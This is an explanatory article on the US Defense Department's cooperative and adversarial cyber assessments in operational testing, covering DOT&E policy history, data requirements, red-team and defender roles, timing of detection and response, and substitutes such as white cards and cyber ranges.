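# Cooperative and adversarial assessments in Pentagon cyber testing

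## Operational testing and the origin of the two-phase cyber test

The US Department of Defense tests its major military systems against simulated cyber attack before judging them ready for use. Since 2014, its procedure has had two phases. In the cooperative assessment (officially the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, or CVPA), testers examine a system openly, with help from the officials buying it. In the adversarial assessment (AA), a team imitating a real attacker attacks the system while trained users carry out a mission with it and defenders try to protect it. The procedure comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the test office).

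### The test office and the other parties to a test

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. At the time, the military services developed new weapons, tested them and reported the results themselves, and many lawmakers suspected that weapons were going into production with flaws that realistic tests would have exposed. Congress therefore established an independent director to oversee such tests and report to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office still reports under section 139 of title 10 of the US Code, and its head describes the job in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as senior adviser to the Secretary on testing.

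An operational test puts a system in realistic conditions, with the kind of people who will use it, to see whether it supports their mission. Developmental testing comes earlier, while engineers are still building the system, to check the design and find faults. For example, a developmental test might establish that a radio rejects forged messages, while an operational test would check whether a battalion using that radio still gets its orders through when an intruder is somewhere on the network. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E* (2018), a guide for people writing test plans, includes the help desk, maintainers, training and support documents in the environment to be tested, along with the hardware and software.

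Different officials oversee developmental and operational testing. According to DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a Defense Acquisition University handbook, developmental testing came under the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who is responsible for getting systems built and bought, while the test office oversaw operational testing for the Secretary. Under the rules in DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the services must review a system's developmental results before its initial operational test can begin.

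Operational test agencies plan each test, carry it out and report on it. Most of these agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, belong to a single service. The test office approves the plans and decides whether the testing was adequate. The program office, which is responsible for developing and buying the system, has to find the money and time for testing. It sets these out in a test and evaluation master plan, which covers all of the program's testing from start to finish.

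The attackers are a red team, a group authorized to attack a system as an enemy would. The defenders range from the system's own administrators to outside security services, because few military systems protect themselves alone. Christensen, May and colleagues (2010), in *Information Assurance Policy Cross Walk Out Brief*, described three tiers of network defence, from local control centres up to a command covering the whole department, and pointed out that a system's security in use depends on protections it inherits from them. A test that leaves out those services therefore doesn't measure the system as it will operate.

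### Why an authorization to operate is not enough

A system normally has an authorization to operate, the formal approval to run it, before it reaches operational testing. CTTSO, a Pentagon technology office for counter-terrorism and special operations, reminds its bidders that federal law and Pentagon policy both require this authorization before operational use. The approving official relies largely on a review of security controls, which are individual safeguards such as unique user accounts, timely software updates and backups. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard catalogue of these controls.

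Program managers could reasonably ask why a system that has passed this review needs another examination. Christensen and colleagues answered with the engineering distinction between verification and validation. Accreditation, the process that led to the authorization, was verification because it confirmed that the required controls were there. The test office's process tested whether those controls helped the system do its job in the conditions where people would use it, which made it validation.

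The 2008 exercises illustrate the difference. DOT&E's *Information Assurance*, a chapter of its report for fiscal year 2008, noted that units usually configured their network audit logs properly but seldom reviewed them. A reviewer checking controls would find the logs in order, yet an intruder could work undisturbed because people rarely read them. DOT&E also observed that certification tended to concentrate on design and preparation, which it labelled "protect", and it wanted operational tests to give more weight to detecting an attack, reacting to it and restoring what was lost.

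The test office has therefore kept the two requirements separate. Its director, J. Michael Gilmore, stated in DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) that the duty to test was independent of any requirement for certification and accreditation. Some program offices still tried to avoid testing. Slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2021) reproduce a list of excuses for avoiding cyber tests, which the test office supplied from around 2017 and 2018. The excuses include that the program already had an authorization to operate, that the test was not in the program's master plan, and that the program had no master plan.

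### From exercise teams to six steps

By 1999, the test office had a policy on evaluating "information assurance", the Pentagon's older term for much of what it now calls cybersecurity. But the sequence of an open examination followed by an attack first appears in military exercises. In the appropriations bill for fiscal year 2003, Congress directed the combatant commands and the services to realistically evaluate information security during their major exercises. The operational test agencies and the National Security Agency (NSA) were to help, and the test office was to oversee the work and report on progress each year.

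DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, from its fiscal year 2004 report, described a cycle built on three teams. The red team began its work about nine months before the exercise. About three months later, a vulnerability team, the Blue Team, examined the networks and told the exercise's commanders what needed repair. An assistance team, the Green Team, then helped the commanders understand, rank and fix the weaknesses. The red team attacked during the exercise.

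Six exercises went through the full cycle that year and twelve had only the vulnerability and assistance teams. Every vulnerability team and every red team found weaknesses, most of them basic, such as unprotected servers and open ports. DOT&E reported significant improvement between the vulnerability team's visit and the red team's attack, and concluded that exercises with the full cycle could hold off more capable attackers. The evidence is thin, because commanders chose whether to accept an attack, and DOT&E itself thought that those who accepted prepared harder. DOT&E also extrapolated its figure for exercises with no assessment. Still, the later procedure kept the cycle's order, with an open search for weaknesses, then time for repairs, then an attack.

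For systems still being bought, the office developed a separate procedure in six steps. The test agencies had already applied it to ten major systems in fiscal year 2008, among them the Global Positioning System and an amphibious assault ship, when a memorandum of 21 January 2009 set out revised procedures. That revision, as DOT&E reported the same year, put more emphasis on detection, reaction and restoration. Christensen and colleagues listed the steps:

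1. Decide whether the procedure covers the program.
2. Review the system's importance to the mission, the confidentiality of its data and its required controls.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Evaluate the system's vulnerabilities in an operational setting.
5. Evaluate how well people can protect the system, detect an attack, react and restore service.
6. Evaluate whether operations can continue after a serious loss.

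Half of the steps involve sorting and paperwork. The later two-phase design is already visible in steps 4 and 5. Christensen and colleagues recommended distinguishing these two steps more clearly, with penetration tests and technical repairs done in step 4 so that step 5 could focus on how the system performed in operation.

The procedure caused confusion. The Army Evaluation Center complained in 2010 that the services, and the test office itself, needed a common understanding of the six steps. Some programs had also read the 2009 memorandum to mean that cyber testing had to wait for the initial operational test, late in a program's life. Gilmore corrected them in DOT&E's *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance* (2010), saying they should test as soon as the system was running on its operational network. Programs could reuse another organisation's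 penetration test if it was less than a year old and came with enough information to judge its adequacy. Gilmore also told programs to name in the master plan the red team they required and the threat it was to imitate.

### The memorandum of 1 August 2014 and its revisions

Gilmore replaced the six steps with the cooperative and adversarial assessments on 1 August 2014. According to a briefing the following year, the change was made because earlier tests had lacked data, mission effects and adversarial testing. A mission effect is a loss in a unit's ability to do its job, caused by either an attack or the response to it. DOT&E had already reported in 2008 that operational tests often yielded very little data about security in use, and that many test events had gone ahead without the firewalls and intrusion detection systems that would protect the real network.

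The new procedure addressed each complaint fairly directly. DOT&E attached lists of the minimum data testers had to collect in each phase. It asked them to express mission effects in the measures a program already used to judge its system's performance, and it called for an NSA-certified adversarial team. Gilmore argued more generally that cyber attack had become as real a threat as missiles or artillery, so operational testers should treat it with the same rigour.

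Every system under the test office's oversight that could send or receive digital information needed cyber testing, even if the data moved only by USB stick. Any system with a two-way connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through both assessments. For the rest, the test agency proposed a level of testing and the test office approved it case by case.

Two years later, in DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016), Gilmore kept the two phases and listed gaps in the test community's tools. Aircraft and vehicles pass data between their components over links that do not use internet protocols, and Gilmore called the ability to test attacks across them "rudimentary". The industrial control systems on ships and bases needed safer test methods, because a careless test could damage them. Gilmore also asked for attacks by radio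 and sonar, and for custom attacks, of the kind a serious adversary would write, on specialised military software. In the adversarial assessment, red teams were to start with activity that was hard to detect and then become more obvious, which would show how good an attacker had to be to escape notice.

A new director, Robert Behler, reissued the procedures on 3 April 2018. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018) superseded the 2014 memorandum, incorporated the one from 2016 and kept both assessments. The main change was a greater emphasis on resilience. Behler told Federal News Network that "we can't test everything", and that a system had to keep operating and recover after an attack. Because virtually every system can be attacked in some way, testers were now to examine how a force would perform after an enemy had shut down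 some of its systems. The office's guide for test planners, issued that May, accordingly listed the attributes to examine as "prevent, mitigate, and recover".

Behler also required testers and program managers to examine the supply chain, which he thought might be the weakest part of a weapon's security. The 2018 procedures dropped a checklist of sixteen measures, based on NIST's catalogue of controls, that the office had still asked testers to verify in 2014. The checklist partly overlapped with the review behind an authorization to operate, and Behler said he did not want testers to believe that completing it proved a system could do its mission under attack.

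### Cancellation and the interim guidebook

The Pentagon had been planning to replace the 2018 procedures for some time before it cancelled them. Slides from CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, show a plan for the test office and its developmental counterpart to write a cyber manual together. The manual would set requirements, and a companion guide would explain how to meet them. The two documents would replace the 2018 procedures, which a single office had signed.

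The cancellation came in December 2024, before any joint guidance was ready. That same month, a new instruction, 5000.98, replaced the one that had governed test and evaluation since 2020, according to DOT&E's *Guidance Archive*. In February 2025 the test office issued an interim guidebook that kept the cooperative and adversarial assessments and was to apply until the joint guidance was ready.

The guidance issued since then is for developmental testers. They received a new edition of their cyber guidebook in June 2025, and a month later CSIAC (2025) still listed an online guidebook for all cyber testing under future work. The manual then awaiting signature took effect on 25 February 2026 as *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued by the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name. It applies only to developmental testing and states explicitly that this does not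 replace operational testing. The operational test director's role under the manual is to coordinate cyber test policy with the under secretary for research and engineering.

In December 2025, the test office's archive page listed the 2016 memorandum as superseded and its successor as "pending". No joint guidance appears to have been published by December 2026, so testers are probably still using the interim guidebook for both assessments.

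## The cooperative assessment: examining a system with the program's help

In a cooperative assessment, testers openly search a system for weaknesses and exploit the ones they find to see where they lead. According to DOT&E in 2014, the assessment was meant to describe the system's security in operating conditions as completely as possible, and it could also replace reconnaissance when the attackers in the second phase had no opportunity to do their own. The operational test agency remains responsible for the assessment even when another organisation's specialists do the technical work.

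Unlike the open examinations that engineers carry out during development, a cooperative assessment requires that the system match what the manufacturer will deliver and that its intended users take part. Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook 2.0, Change 1* (2020), those users must be actual soldiers, sailors, airmen or marines. The surrounding network should include its usual defences, reaching at least one level beyond the system. A test of a radio might include the firewall and monitoring service of the base network it plugs into. The test office must approve any departure from these conditions beforehand.

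*Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), the Department of Defense manual that now governs this work, uses the much wider term "cooperative test" for any open test against live threats, including physical ones, so a controlled explosion beside a vehicle could qualify. The cooperative assessment is the cyber version that testers carry out in operating conditions.

### What the program hands over

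The program office starts by giving the testers its documents. The 2020 guidebook's list includes network diagrams, user manuals, training materials, technical specifications, the paperwork behind the authorization to operate and the results of earlier tests, as well as proprietary material. The program should already have fixed or mitigated any known fault serious enough to affect the mission, or explained why it can't.

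The architecture documents matter most for planning because they show testers the possible routes into the system. In its 2018 guide for test planners, DOT&E asked for documentation of the main subsystems, the links between them and the protocol each link uses. It gave the example of a target identification function that receives data from a tactical radio network and, over a separate data bus, from a fire control radar. DOT&E also asked for a record of every external connection, including indirect ones. A maintenance laptop that a technician plugs in once a month is an indirect connection, and even a weapon with no network cable may have one.

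The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) does more than read documents. Its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) requires full access to the system and requires engineers who know it well to accompany the testers, at the program office's expense. About thirty days before the test, the team visits the ship or site to find out where it can plug in, where cables run and where it can handle classified data. It also finalizes a list of components that testers must leave alone.

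Testers accept that list in exchange for the program's help. They learn nothing directly about a component they may not touch, and a program could in principle put its most fragile parts off limits. OPTEVFOR's safeguard is a scoring board, which normally meets within 30 days of the team uploading its data. The board checks that the data are complete and identifies limitations and departures from the plan.

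### From scans to penetration tests

The guidance lists activities and leaves their order to the test agency, but the results of each tend to narrow the next. After reading the documents, testers usually scan the system with software that looks for known flaws and unsafe settings. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, they use an inventory of the system's software components to build a list of weaknesses to test for. At a minimum, they scan for everything in the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of software flaws. They report scans made with login credentials, which can read each program's version from inside the machine, and scans made without them, which show what an outsider would see.

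Scanners work least well on the most unusual military systems. A program written for one missile has no entry in a public catalogue, so a scanner could miss a serious flaw in it.

Testers use physical inspection and interviews to check what software can't. For example, they check whether an unauthorized person could get to a data port, and they ask administrators whether anyone reads the audit logs.

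Password tests show how well people have chosen and protected their credentials. Testers typically take the scrambled passwords a system stores and run guessing software against them. DOT&E allowed for systems that use physical tokens instead of passwords.

Testers then check which suspected weaknesses are real. A scanner may flag an old version of a program that the vendor has already patched, or a flaw in a feature that is not switched on. For scans during development, the Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook recommends comparing the results of several tools and checking them by hand. It also recommends adding engineers who know the system's physical and architectural limits to the team, though it acknowledges that such people are scarce.

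Penetration testing then establishes how much access each weakness gives. The testers try to defeat the system's security features, and if they get in, they keep going. OPTEVFOR's testers extract useful information, keep control of the machine for later use and try to reach other networks. OPTEVFOR's main results are cyber deficiencies rather than isolated flaws. It defines a cyber deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of them, that would let an adversary affect the mission from a specific foothold. Suppose a maintenance laptop still has its factory password and can open a shared folder containing the files a ship loads before each mission. A reviewer might rate each fault as minor, but together they would let someone with the laptop alter the ship's instructions.

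A tester's starting access is therefore part of the finding. The 2024 manual lists three starting conditions: no access of any kind, both physical access and a login, and a login without physical access. Testers must try all that apply. There is no separate condition for someone who has physical access but no login, such as a cleaner.

Full access makes the search much more efficient, but it limits what testers can conclude from a finding. If testers with network diagrams and an engineer beside them find a route to a weapon's fire control, they know the route exists and leads at least that far. They still don't know whether a real attacker would find it, since the attacker would lack the diagrams but might have a year to look. A clean result is weaker evidence than a finding because a team working for a limited period may miss some vulnerabilities, even though DOT&E's stated goal in 2014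 was to identify every significant one.

### The data required in 2014 and 2025

The 2014 memorandum had separate data lists for each phase. The 2024 manual replaced them with reporting requirements that apply to both cooperative and adversarial tests, and these were in force throughout 2025. The interim guidebook of February 2025 adds an appendix of data requirements for the cooperative assessment alone. The table compares the 2014 lists with the manual's requirements.

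| Subject | DOT&E, 2014 | Department of Defense, in force in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weakness | Description, subsystem, severity code, implications for protection, detection, reaction and restoration | Description, location, severity score, patching status |
| Each attempt | Technique, tools, starting point, time to execute, success or failure, difficulty grade | Source and target, tool, privilege level, network address, time on keyboard, timeline, result |
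| Each success | Systems affected | Proof of success, access gained, configuration, root cause, how detectable the attack was |
| Passwords | Number tried and number cracked, with privilege level, difficulty and reason for each weak one | No separate count |
| Security controls | Checklist of sixteen measures | No separate checklist |
| Detections | No timing in this phase | Who or what noticed, how and when, plus false alarms |

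The difficulty grades in the 2014 list describe the least capable attacker who could use a technique:

- **Low:** someone with no formal training or material support could do it. DOT&E's example was a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's attack tools.
- **Medium:** it takes some formal training and material support, but not a top-level attacker.
- **High:** it takes state-of-the-art training and ample material support, such as a nation state has.

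The same memorandum's checklist for test plans calls these grades novice, skilled and expert, which is probably clearer. The grades depend on the testers' judgement and don't measure how hard the testers had to work. A specialist might need two days to find a flaw that any amateur could exploit once it was published.

The starting point is the place, inside or outside the system, from which a scan or an attempt begins. The other entries are hard to interpret without it. Taking over a server in ten minutes is alarming if the tester began on the public internet, but much less so if the tester began at the administrator's computer. Execution times need similar care because they leave out much of the discovery work that the program's documents made unnecessary.

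Failed attempts are important because they show what the testers tried. Five cracked passwords out of ten would point to a careless organisation, while five out of five thousand might be a few forgotten accounts. If every low-difficulty technique failed and one high-difficulty technique worked, the failures are some evidence that the system can keep out amateurs. A report containing only the success would omit that evidence. The manual therefore requires the same details for every activity, "successful or not", and suggests time-stamped records of the commands that testers typed, with their comments. Analysts at the test office can then reconstruct the test without relying on the team's summary.

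The manual's reporting requirements contain no difficulty grades, but Navy testers still make a similar judgement when they rate how serious a deficiency is. OPTEVFOR considers how many layers of physical security an attacker would have to pass, whether the attack needs special credentials or knowledge of the target, and whether it works with publicly available code or requires custom development. It also considers what the testers assumed through white cards, the simulated events that stand in for something they couldn't do. This approach separates factors that the older grades combined. A single grade couldn't show both that an attack needs no skill and that it depends on entering a locked compartment.

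### Why the defenders hold back their response

The defenders stay on duty during a cooperative assessment. When they notice the testers, they record what they detected and how they would have responded, without acting on it, so that the examination can continue.

Defenders hold back during a cooperative assessment so that testers can find more weaknesses. For example, a defender might notice that testers logged in with a stolen password twenty minutes earlier. If the defender disabled the account, as he or she normally would, the testers might spend the rest of the day getting back in and never discover that the account also opened a server holding targeting data. Leaving the account alone lets the testers find that second weakness, so the program can fix both.

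The defender's note provides some evidence about detection, since it shows that the monitoring tools picked up this activity and that a person understood the alert. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual calls for testers to match detections with known actions, which separates a real detection from an unrelated alarm the same morning. But the test conditions can make detection more or less likely than it would normally be. Defenders who know about the test may watch more closely than usual, and testers who aren't hiding will set off alarms that a careful intruder would avoid. A defender might also ignore a genuine warning because it looks like part of the test.

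Nobody carried out the response, so there is no evidence about whether it would have worked. The defender might have disabled the wrong account, or the intruder might already have created another. The response could also have done harm, for example by locking out an officer during an operation. The manual calls for data on such side effects, which can be collected only when someone carries out the response.

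The pause also affects how to interpret the testers' later progress. In the example, they reach the targeting server after a defender has spotted them. The server can therefore be reached from that account when nobody interferes, but the defender might have thrown a real intruder out before then.

The Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook tells planners to use the cooperative assessment to examine all three attributes of resilience: preventing an attack, mitigating it (which includes detection and response) and recovering from it. The Navy's OPTEVFOR, however, uses data from this phase to judge only prevention. The Navy's narrower use seems better founded. Testers can check that backups and a recovery plan exist, and the absence of either would be a finding, but their existence doesn't show how well a crew would recover under attack.

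### How it differs from other security checks

A compliance review checks whether a system has the safeguards that its rules require. A cooperative assessment may include such checks, and the sixteen measures in the 2014 list were all of this kind, but the testers also try to get past the safeguards. The 2020 guidebook reproduces an unnamed program's account of the difference. The program had finished checking its controls and settings and expected to submit the paperwork for its authorization to operate. A cooperative test during development then found weaknesses that all of those checks had missed. The program manager thought them too risky to leave and postponed the next test, which was adversarial. The developer found that repairing the weaknesses after initial operational testing would have cost significantly more than repairing them right away.

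The department chose this single case for a guidebook that promotes such tests, so we can infer little from it about how often reviews miss serious weaknesses. But it shows that a program can pass its control checks and still have weaknesses that its own manager won't accept. One of the excuses that NDIA reproduced is that a different review, the government's FedRAMP approval scheme for cloud services, should cover all of a program's testing.

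An automated scan is only one of the assessment's inputs. It produces a list of suspected flaws, and somebody still has to confirm them, combine them and find out what an attacker could reach. The manual reflects this difference by requiring a test plan for cooperative tests but not for automated software assurance scripts.

The comparison with a commercial penetration test is closer, because the techniques overlap heavily. The manual defines penetration testing as a test in which assessors work under constraints to defeat a system's security features, and that definition would fit much commercial work. A company can also give its testers full documentation and ask them to follow every weakness to the end. The main differences are who controls the test and what it has to cover. A commercial client usually chooses the scope, pays the testers and decides who sees the report. A Pentagon program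 office also pays, but an operational test agency owns the assessment and, for major programs, the test office approves the plan and receives the data. The system has to be in operating condition with its real users, and the agency must report failed attempts as well as successful ones. A commercial test that met all of these conditions would provide much the same evidence.

### When a penetration test disrupts a mission

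Some cases seem to fall between the two phases. For example, during a cooperative assessment on a ship, a tester might send a badly formed message that stops an industrial controller, so that a radar loses its cooling and the crew has to abandon an exercise. The test would then have produced a mission effect, which is the chief concern of the adversarial assessment.

The test is still a cooperative assessment, because the phase depends on how the agency set up the test. The testers worked openly, with the program's help, and the defenders were holding back. The classification would be the same if the program had agreed to the disruption beforehand. Having real users present doesn't change it either, since a cooperative assessment requires them.

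The accident still proves that this message, sent from the tester's starting point, can stop the controller, and that the radar depends on the controller. The testers should record it like any other successful attempt, with the root cause and the configuration at the time. It doesn't show that an enemy could have reached that starting point unnoticed, or that defenders who were free to act would have failed to prevent the damage.

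The crew's recovery is harder to classify. Nobody planned the failure, so the crew actually had to restore the radar, and the time it took is better evidence about recovery than this phase normally provides. But the tester was probably standing nearby and could explain at once what had happened. A crew under real attack would first have to work out that the fault was an attack, which might take longer than the repair.

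## The adversarial assessment: attacking a defended system during its mission

An adversarial assessment evaluates a whole unit. In 2014, DOT&E described its purpose as assessing whether a unit equipped with the system could support its missions while withstanding realistic cyber attack. The result depends on whether the attack stops the mission or the crew can work around the damage, so a system with several known weaknesses could do better than a system with only one.

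### Planning an attack with the program's help

The test is called "adversarial" because it focuses on an enemy's attack on a mission, although the program office helps to plan the test and pays for it. OPTEVFOR starts planning at least nine months ahead, and may need more than a year for a whole ship. Its planners go through the important components with engineers who know the system and ask what would happen if each one failed or carried false information. The program office also has to arrange and pay for restoring the system to its normal state afterwards.

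Without this help, a red team might spend its time on an office server irrelevant to the mission. OPTEVFOR's planners write objectives from an attacker's point of view: get in, stay in, move through the system and cause a particular effect, such as denying a service or stealing data. The red team chooses its own techniques during the test.

Suppose an air base uses a planning system to send out twelve cargo flights a day. Taking over the planning server would be only a step toward the attackers' objective, which might be to delay flights by corrupting the loading plans. Observers would then need to count late departures as well as compromised machines. In its 2024 manual, the Department of Defense asks testers to represent both the most likely and the most dangerous adversary actions, which may call for different objectives. Stealing the flight schedule might be more likely than corrupting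 the loading plans, but less dangerous to that day's flights.

OPTEVFOR turns the planned attacks into storyboards, in which the attacker is an outsider, nearsider or insider, depending on how close they are to the system. The storyboards draw on findings from the cooperative assessment, so a team that followed them rigidly would mostly confirm what testers already knew. To avoid this, DOT&E asked in 2016 that every adversarial assessment leave room for discovering new ways into the system. The 2024 manual also lets cyber testers explore freely within the limits set by safety, the law and the test plan.

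Some of those limits apply to individual components. As in the cooperative assessment, testers can't touch anything on the off-limits list. OPTEVFOR also has a looser category, "no effect/no strike", for components that the red team may pass through but doesn't target. A network switch between the attackers and the planning server might fall into this category. It preserves more realism than the off-limits list because the attackers' route stays open.

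### The attack, the defence and the record

The unit begins its mission with trained operators, the normal network configuration and the network's usual traffic. The systems that exchange data with the one under test should also be running. Realistic traffic matters because defenders can spot an intruder's activity much more easily on a quiet network than among thousands of ordinary connections.

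The red team then looks for a foothold and works towards its objective. Under DOT&E's 2014 procedures, the team was to exploit weaknesses fully and try to cause mission effects, because a commander can't tell from a list of compromised machines whether the unit could still do its job. At the air base, the attackers might start with a clerk's account, use it to reach the planning server and then alter the loading plans.

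Meanwhile, the defenders respond as they would in service. Unlike in a cooperative assessment, they can disable the clerk's account or disconnect the server. DOT&E listed three groups to include where they fall within the scope of the test: local users and administrators, defenders at command level, and the outside organisations that provide network defence to many units. Leaving out the outside organisations could make the response look too fast, because a local administrator may have to wait for their permission to isolate a server, or too weak, because those organisations may have better tools.

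Advance warning can make defenders look more capable than they are, so the 2024 manual requires test plans to describe how testers will assess what the defenders knew beforehand. Complete secrecy is hard to achieve because many people help prepare the test, but a record of who knew what lets analysts discount some of the detections.

Observers from the test agency watch the users, the defenders and the red team, and the red team delivers its own report and data. Analysts need all of these records because each one is ambiguous without the others. Suppose the red team's log shows a file change at 10:04, the defenders' log shows an alert at 10:31, and a loading clerk reports a wrong weight at 10:50. Together, these suggest that the alert came 27 minutes after the attack and 19 minutes before anyone felt its effects. If analysts had only the clerk's report, they might mistake the wrong weight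 for a typing error. The red team's log alone wouldn't show whether the defenders had missed the change or had noticed it and judged it harmless.

The test continues after the attack has taken effect. Under the 2024 manual, testers follow what users, maintainers and defenders do until those groups have fully restored the affected system.

### Five separate measures

DOT&E's 2014 list of minimum data for this phase has been superseded, but it separates the measures clearly. The last column below applies them to the invented air base.

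| Measure | Data in DOT&E's 2014 list | Air base example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Each attack's starting position, technique, target, objective, difficulty, duration and result | A stolen password opens the planning server; two other attempts fail |
| Detection | Time to detect each intrusion, gain in privileges or exploitation, and the means of detection | An automatic alert leads an administrator to the intruder |
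| Response | Each defensive action, who took it, how long it took and whether it worked; time to mitigate each detected intrusion | The outside provider isolates the server |
| Restoration | Time to restore each lost mission capability, and the steps taken | Staff reload the plans from a backup |
| Mission effect | Reduction in a measure of performance, or an expert rating where testers can't measure directly | Nine flights leave on time instead of twelve |

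A unit can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. It might have poor protection but respond quickly, or have excellent detection but no working backup. A single overall score would not show which part needs repair.

Detection times are especially easy to misread because an intrusion that nobody notices has no detection time and is left out of the average. If defenders caught three intrusions out of ten, each after 20 minutes, their average would be 20 minutes even though they had missed seven. Readers therefore need the proportion of intrusions detected as well as the times. How defenders detected an intrusion also matters, because an alert from a monitoring tool is better evidence about the unit's defences than a user happening to see the cursor move.

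The response data include actions by ordinary users. DOT&E wanted testers to assess whether typical operators could carry out their procedures, since a reporting procedure is of little use if a loading clerk doesn't know about it.

Reporting mission effects in the system's usual performance measures makes them meaningful to the people who fly the aircraft, but it requires a baseline. If bad weather usually delays one flight in twelve and only nine leave on time during an attack, the attack probably delayed two flights, not three. Stolen data are harder to measure this way. All twelve flights might leave on time while the attackers copy next week's schedule, which would cause harm only later, if an enemy used it. For this reason, DOT&E accepted losses of confidentiality as mission effects, alongside false data and lost service.

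Later documents group the measures under "prevent", "mitigate" and "recover", but define these headings differently. OPTEVFOR's definition of "mitigate" includes detecting and responding to an attack that has got through. The 2024 manual puts the ability to detect, identify and respond to a threat under "prevent", and uses "mitigate" for limiting the effect of a weakness. A unit with slow defenders could be rated poorly under "mitigate" in a Navy report and under "prevent" in one that follows the 2024 manual. It is safer to compare the underlying times and results than the headings.

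### When detection comes too late

Protection, detection and response all matter to the mission partly through their timing. An invented example shows how. The clock starts when the red team first enters the air base's network:

- At 50 minutes, the defenders detect the intrusion.
- At 90 minutes, the corrupted loading plans stop flights from leaving.
- At 110 minutes, 60 minutes after detecting the intrusion, the defenders contain it.

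The defenders protect the mission only if

detection time + response time < time to effect.

Here the left side is 50 + 60 = 110 minutes and the right side is 90, so the defenders are 20 minutes too late. They detected the attack well before it did any damage, and their response worked, but the flights still stopped. A report that recorded only that they detected and contained the attack would make this look like a success.

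The sum also helps to identify possible repairs. With the same response time, the defenders would have to notice the intrusion before minute 30. With the same detection time, they would have to contain it in less than 40 minutes, perhaps by letting a local administrator isolate the server without waiting for permission. If everything else stayed the same, the program could instead add a login step that delayed the attackers by more than 20 minutes. These repairs usually fall to different people, since one manager rarely controls monitoring, authority to act and system design.

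All three times have to come from the same attack. Suppose that in a test, attackers take three hours on average to achieve their effect, and defenders take two hours on average to detect and contain them. The defenders could still lose to every attack that takes less than an hour. Comparing averages would hide this, so DOT&E's requirement to record times for each intrusion is important.

The time to effect also depends partly on the attackers' choices. A red team with two weeks on site has reason to move quickly, while a real intruder might wait for months and corrupt the plans on the first day of a war. Waiting gives the defenders more chances to find the intruder, but if they don't, the final step could take seconds. The 90 minutes in the example is therefore the result of one attack by one team, rather than a fixed property of the system. A unit that beats it by ten minutes might not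 stop the next attack in time.

"Contained" needs a strict definition too. If the defenders disable the clerk's account at minute 70 and the attackers switch to another account, the response has failed and the timing continues. Analysts can usually tell whether the attack was contained only by comparing the defenders' log with the red team's.

### Restoring the mission and removing the attacker

The flights remain off schedule after the defenders contain the attack at minute 110, because the loading plans are still wrong. The staff might need until minute 200 to reload them from a backup, in which case the mission would remain at a standstill for 90 minutes after containment.

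Conversely, the staff might switch to printed plans at minute 100 and get aircraft moving again while the intruder is still in the network. Under OPTEVFOR's definition of recovery, the aim is to return to a known good condition, but the minimum is enough capability to complete the mission. A unit working from printed plans has reached only that minimum. If the staff reload the backup before anyone removes the intruder, the attackers may corrupt the plans again.

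DOT&E recorded the time to mitigate an intrusion separately from the time to restore a mission capability. Testers would miss the restoration time if they stopped as soon as the defenders declared the network clean, and could miss the mitigation time if they stopped when flights resumed.

A defensive response can also harm the mission. Suppose the defenders in the example act faster and disconnect the planning server at minute 70. They beat the attackers by 20 minutes, but no one can open a loading plan, so the flights stop. The response succeeds as network defence, but the unit still suffers the loss the attackers wanted to cause.

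Disconnecting the server might still be the right decision, for example if it delays the unit by half an hour when the attack would have delayed it by a whole day. To judge this, analysts need to separate the delay caused by the attack from the delay caused by the response, which requires time-stamped records from both the users and the defenders. They should also consider whether an enemy could exploit the defenders' habits. If a noisy but harmless scan is enough to make the base disconnect its own server, an attacker may be able to disrupt the mission without reaching the server.

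### White cards, cyber ranges and expert estimates

Some attacks are too dangerous to carry out on a working system. For example, a red team that could shut down a ship's steering shouldn't do so in a busy channel. Testers have three main substitutes for such attacks, each with a drawback.

A white card is a simulated event. In 2014, DOT&E allowed white cards in two situations, and only when necessary. In the first, the system is too fragile or too important to operations for the red team to complete an attack. The team might stop after reaching the steering controller, and an observer would then tell the crew that the steering has failed. In the second, the red team can't break in, but the testers still want to see how the defenders would react. An observer might then tell the defenders that someone has found an intruder on a particular server.

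Each card stands in for one step in the chain of events, so the test provides no evidence about that step. If an observer announces the intruder, the test can show how the defenders respond but not whether they would have detected the intruder themselves. If an observer announces a steering failure, the test can show how the crew restores steering, but not whether the attack would have caused the failure or whether the crew would have noticed it as quickly. A card can also simplify the problem by giving the crew a diagnosis, such as "The steering has failed because of a cyber attack," that they might otherwise have needed an hour to reach.

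DOT&E required testers to record each card's contents and when they issued it. Without that record, a reader might mistake a simulated breach for a real one.

A cyber range is a closed network that reproduces a system and its surroundings. DOT&E allowed ranges and other simulations when operational limits or security made them necessary, provided the tools were validated and had its approval. OPTEVFOR uses them only after testers have exhausted the options for using the real environment. Its reasons for considering one include a risk to life, damage that would leave a unit unable to meet its commitments, and the lack of an available ship or aircraft.

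A range lets the red team finish the attack. It can stop a copy of the steering controller and see what fails next without endangering anyone. But the copy may differ from the original. OPTEVFOR warns that testers may waste effort on weaknesses that exist only on the range and miss real ones that the range doesn't reproduce. It requires the program office to list the differences in hardware, software and connections. Testing on a nearly identical copy might count as a minor limitation if a test on the real system follows, but testing on a very different copy with no later test should count as at least a major one.

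OPTEVFOR considers it very difficult to ensure that operators respond authentically in a laboratory or on a range, and warns that testers may be unable to reach a conclusion about the system's survivability. An operator might disconnect a server without hesitation on a range, knowing that nothing real depends on it, but wait for an officer's approval at sea. Ranges are therefore much better for finding out what an attack does to equipment than for timing a crew's response.

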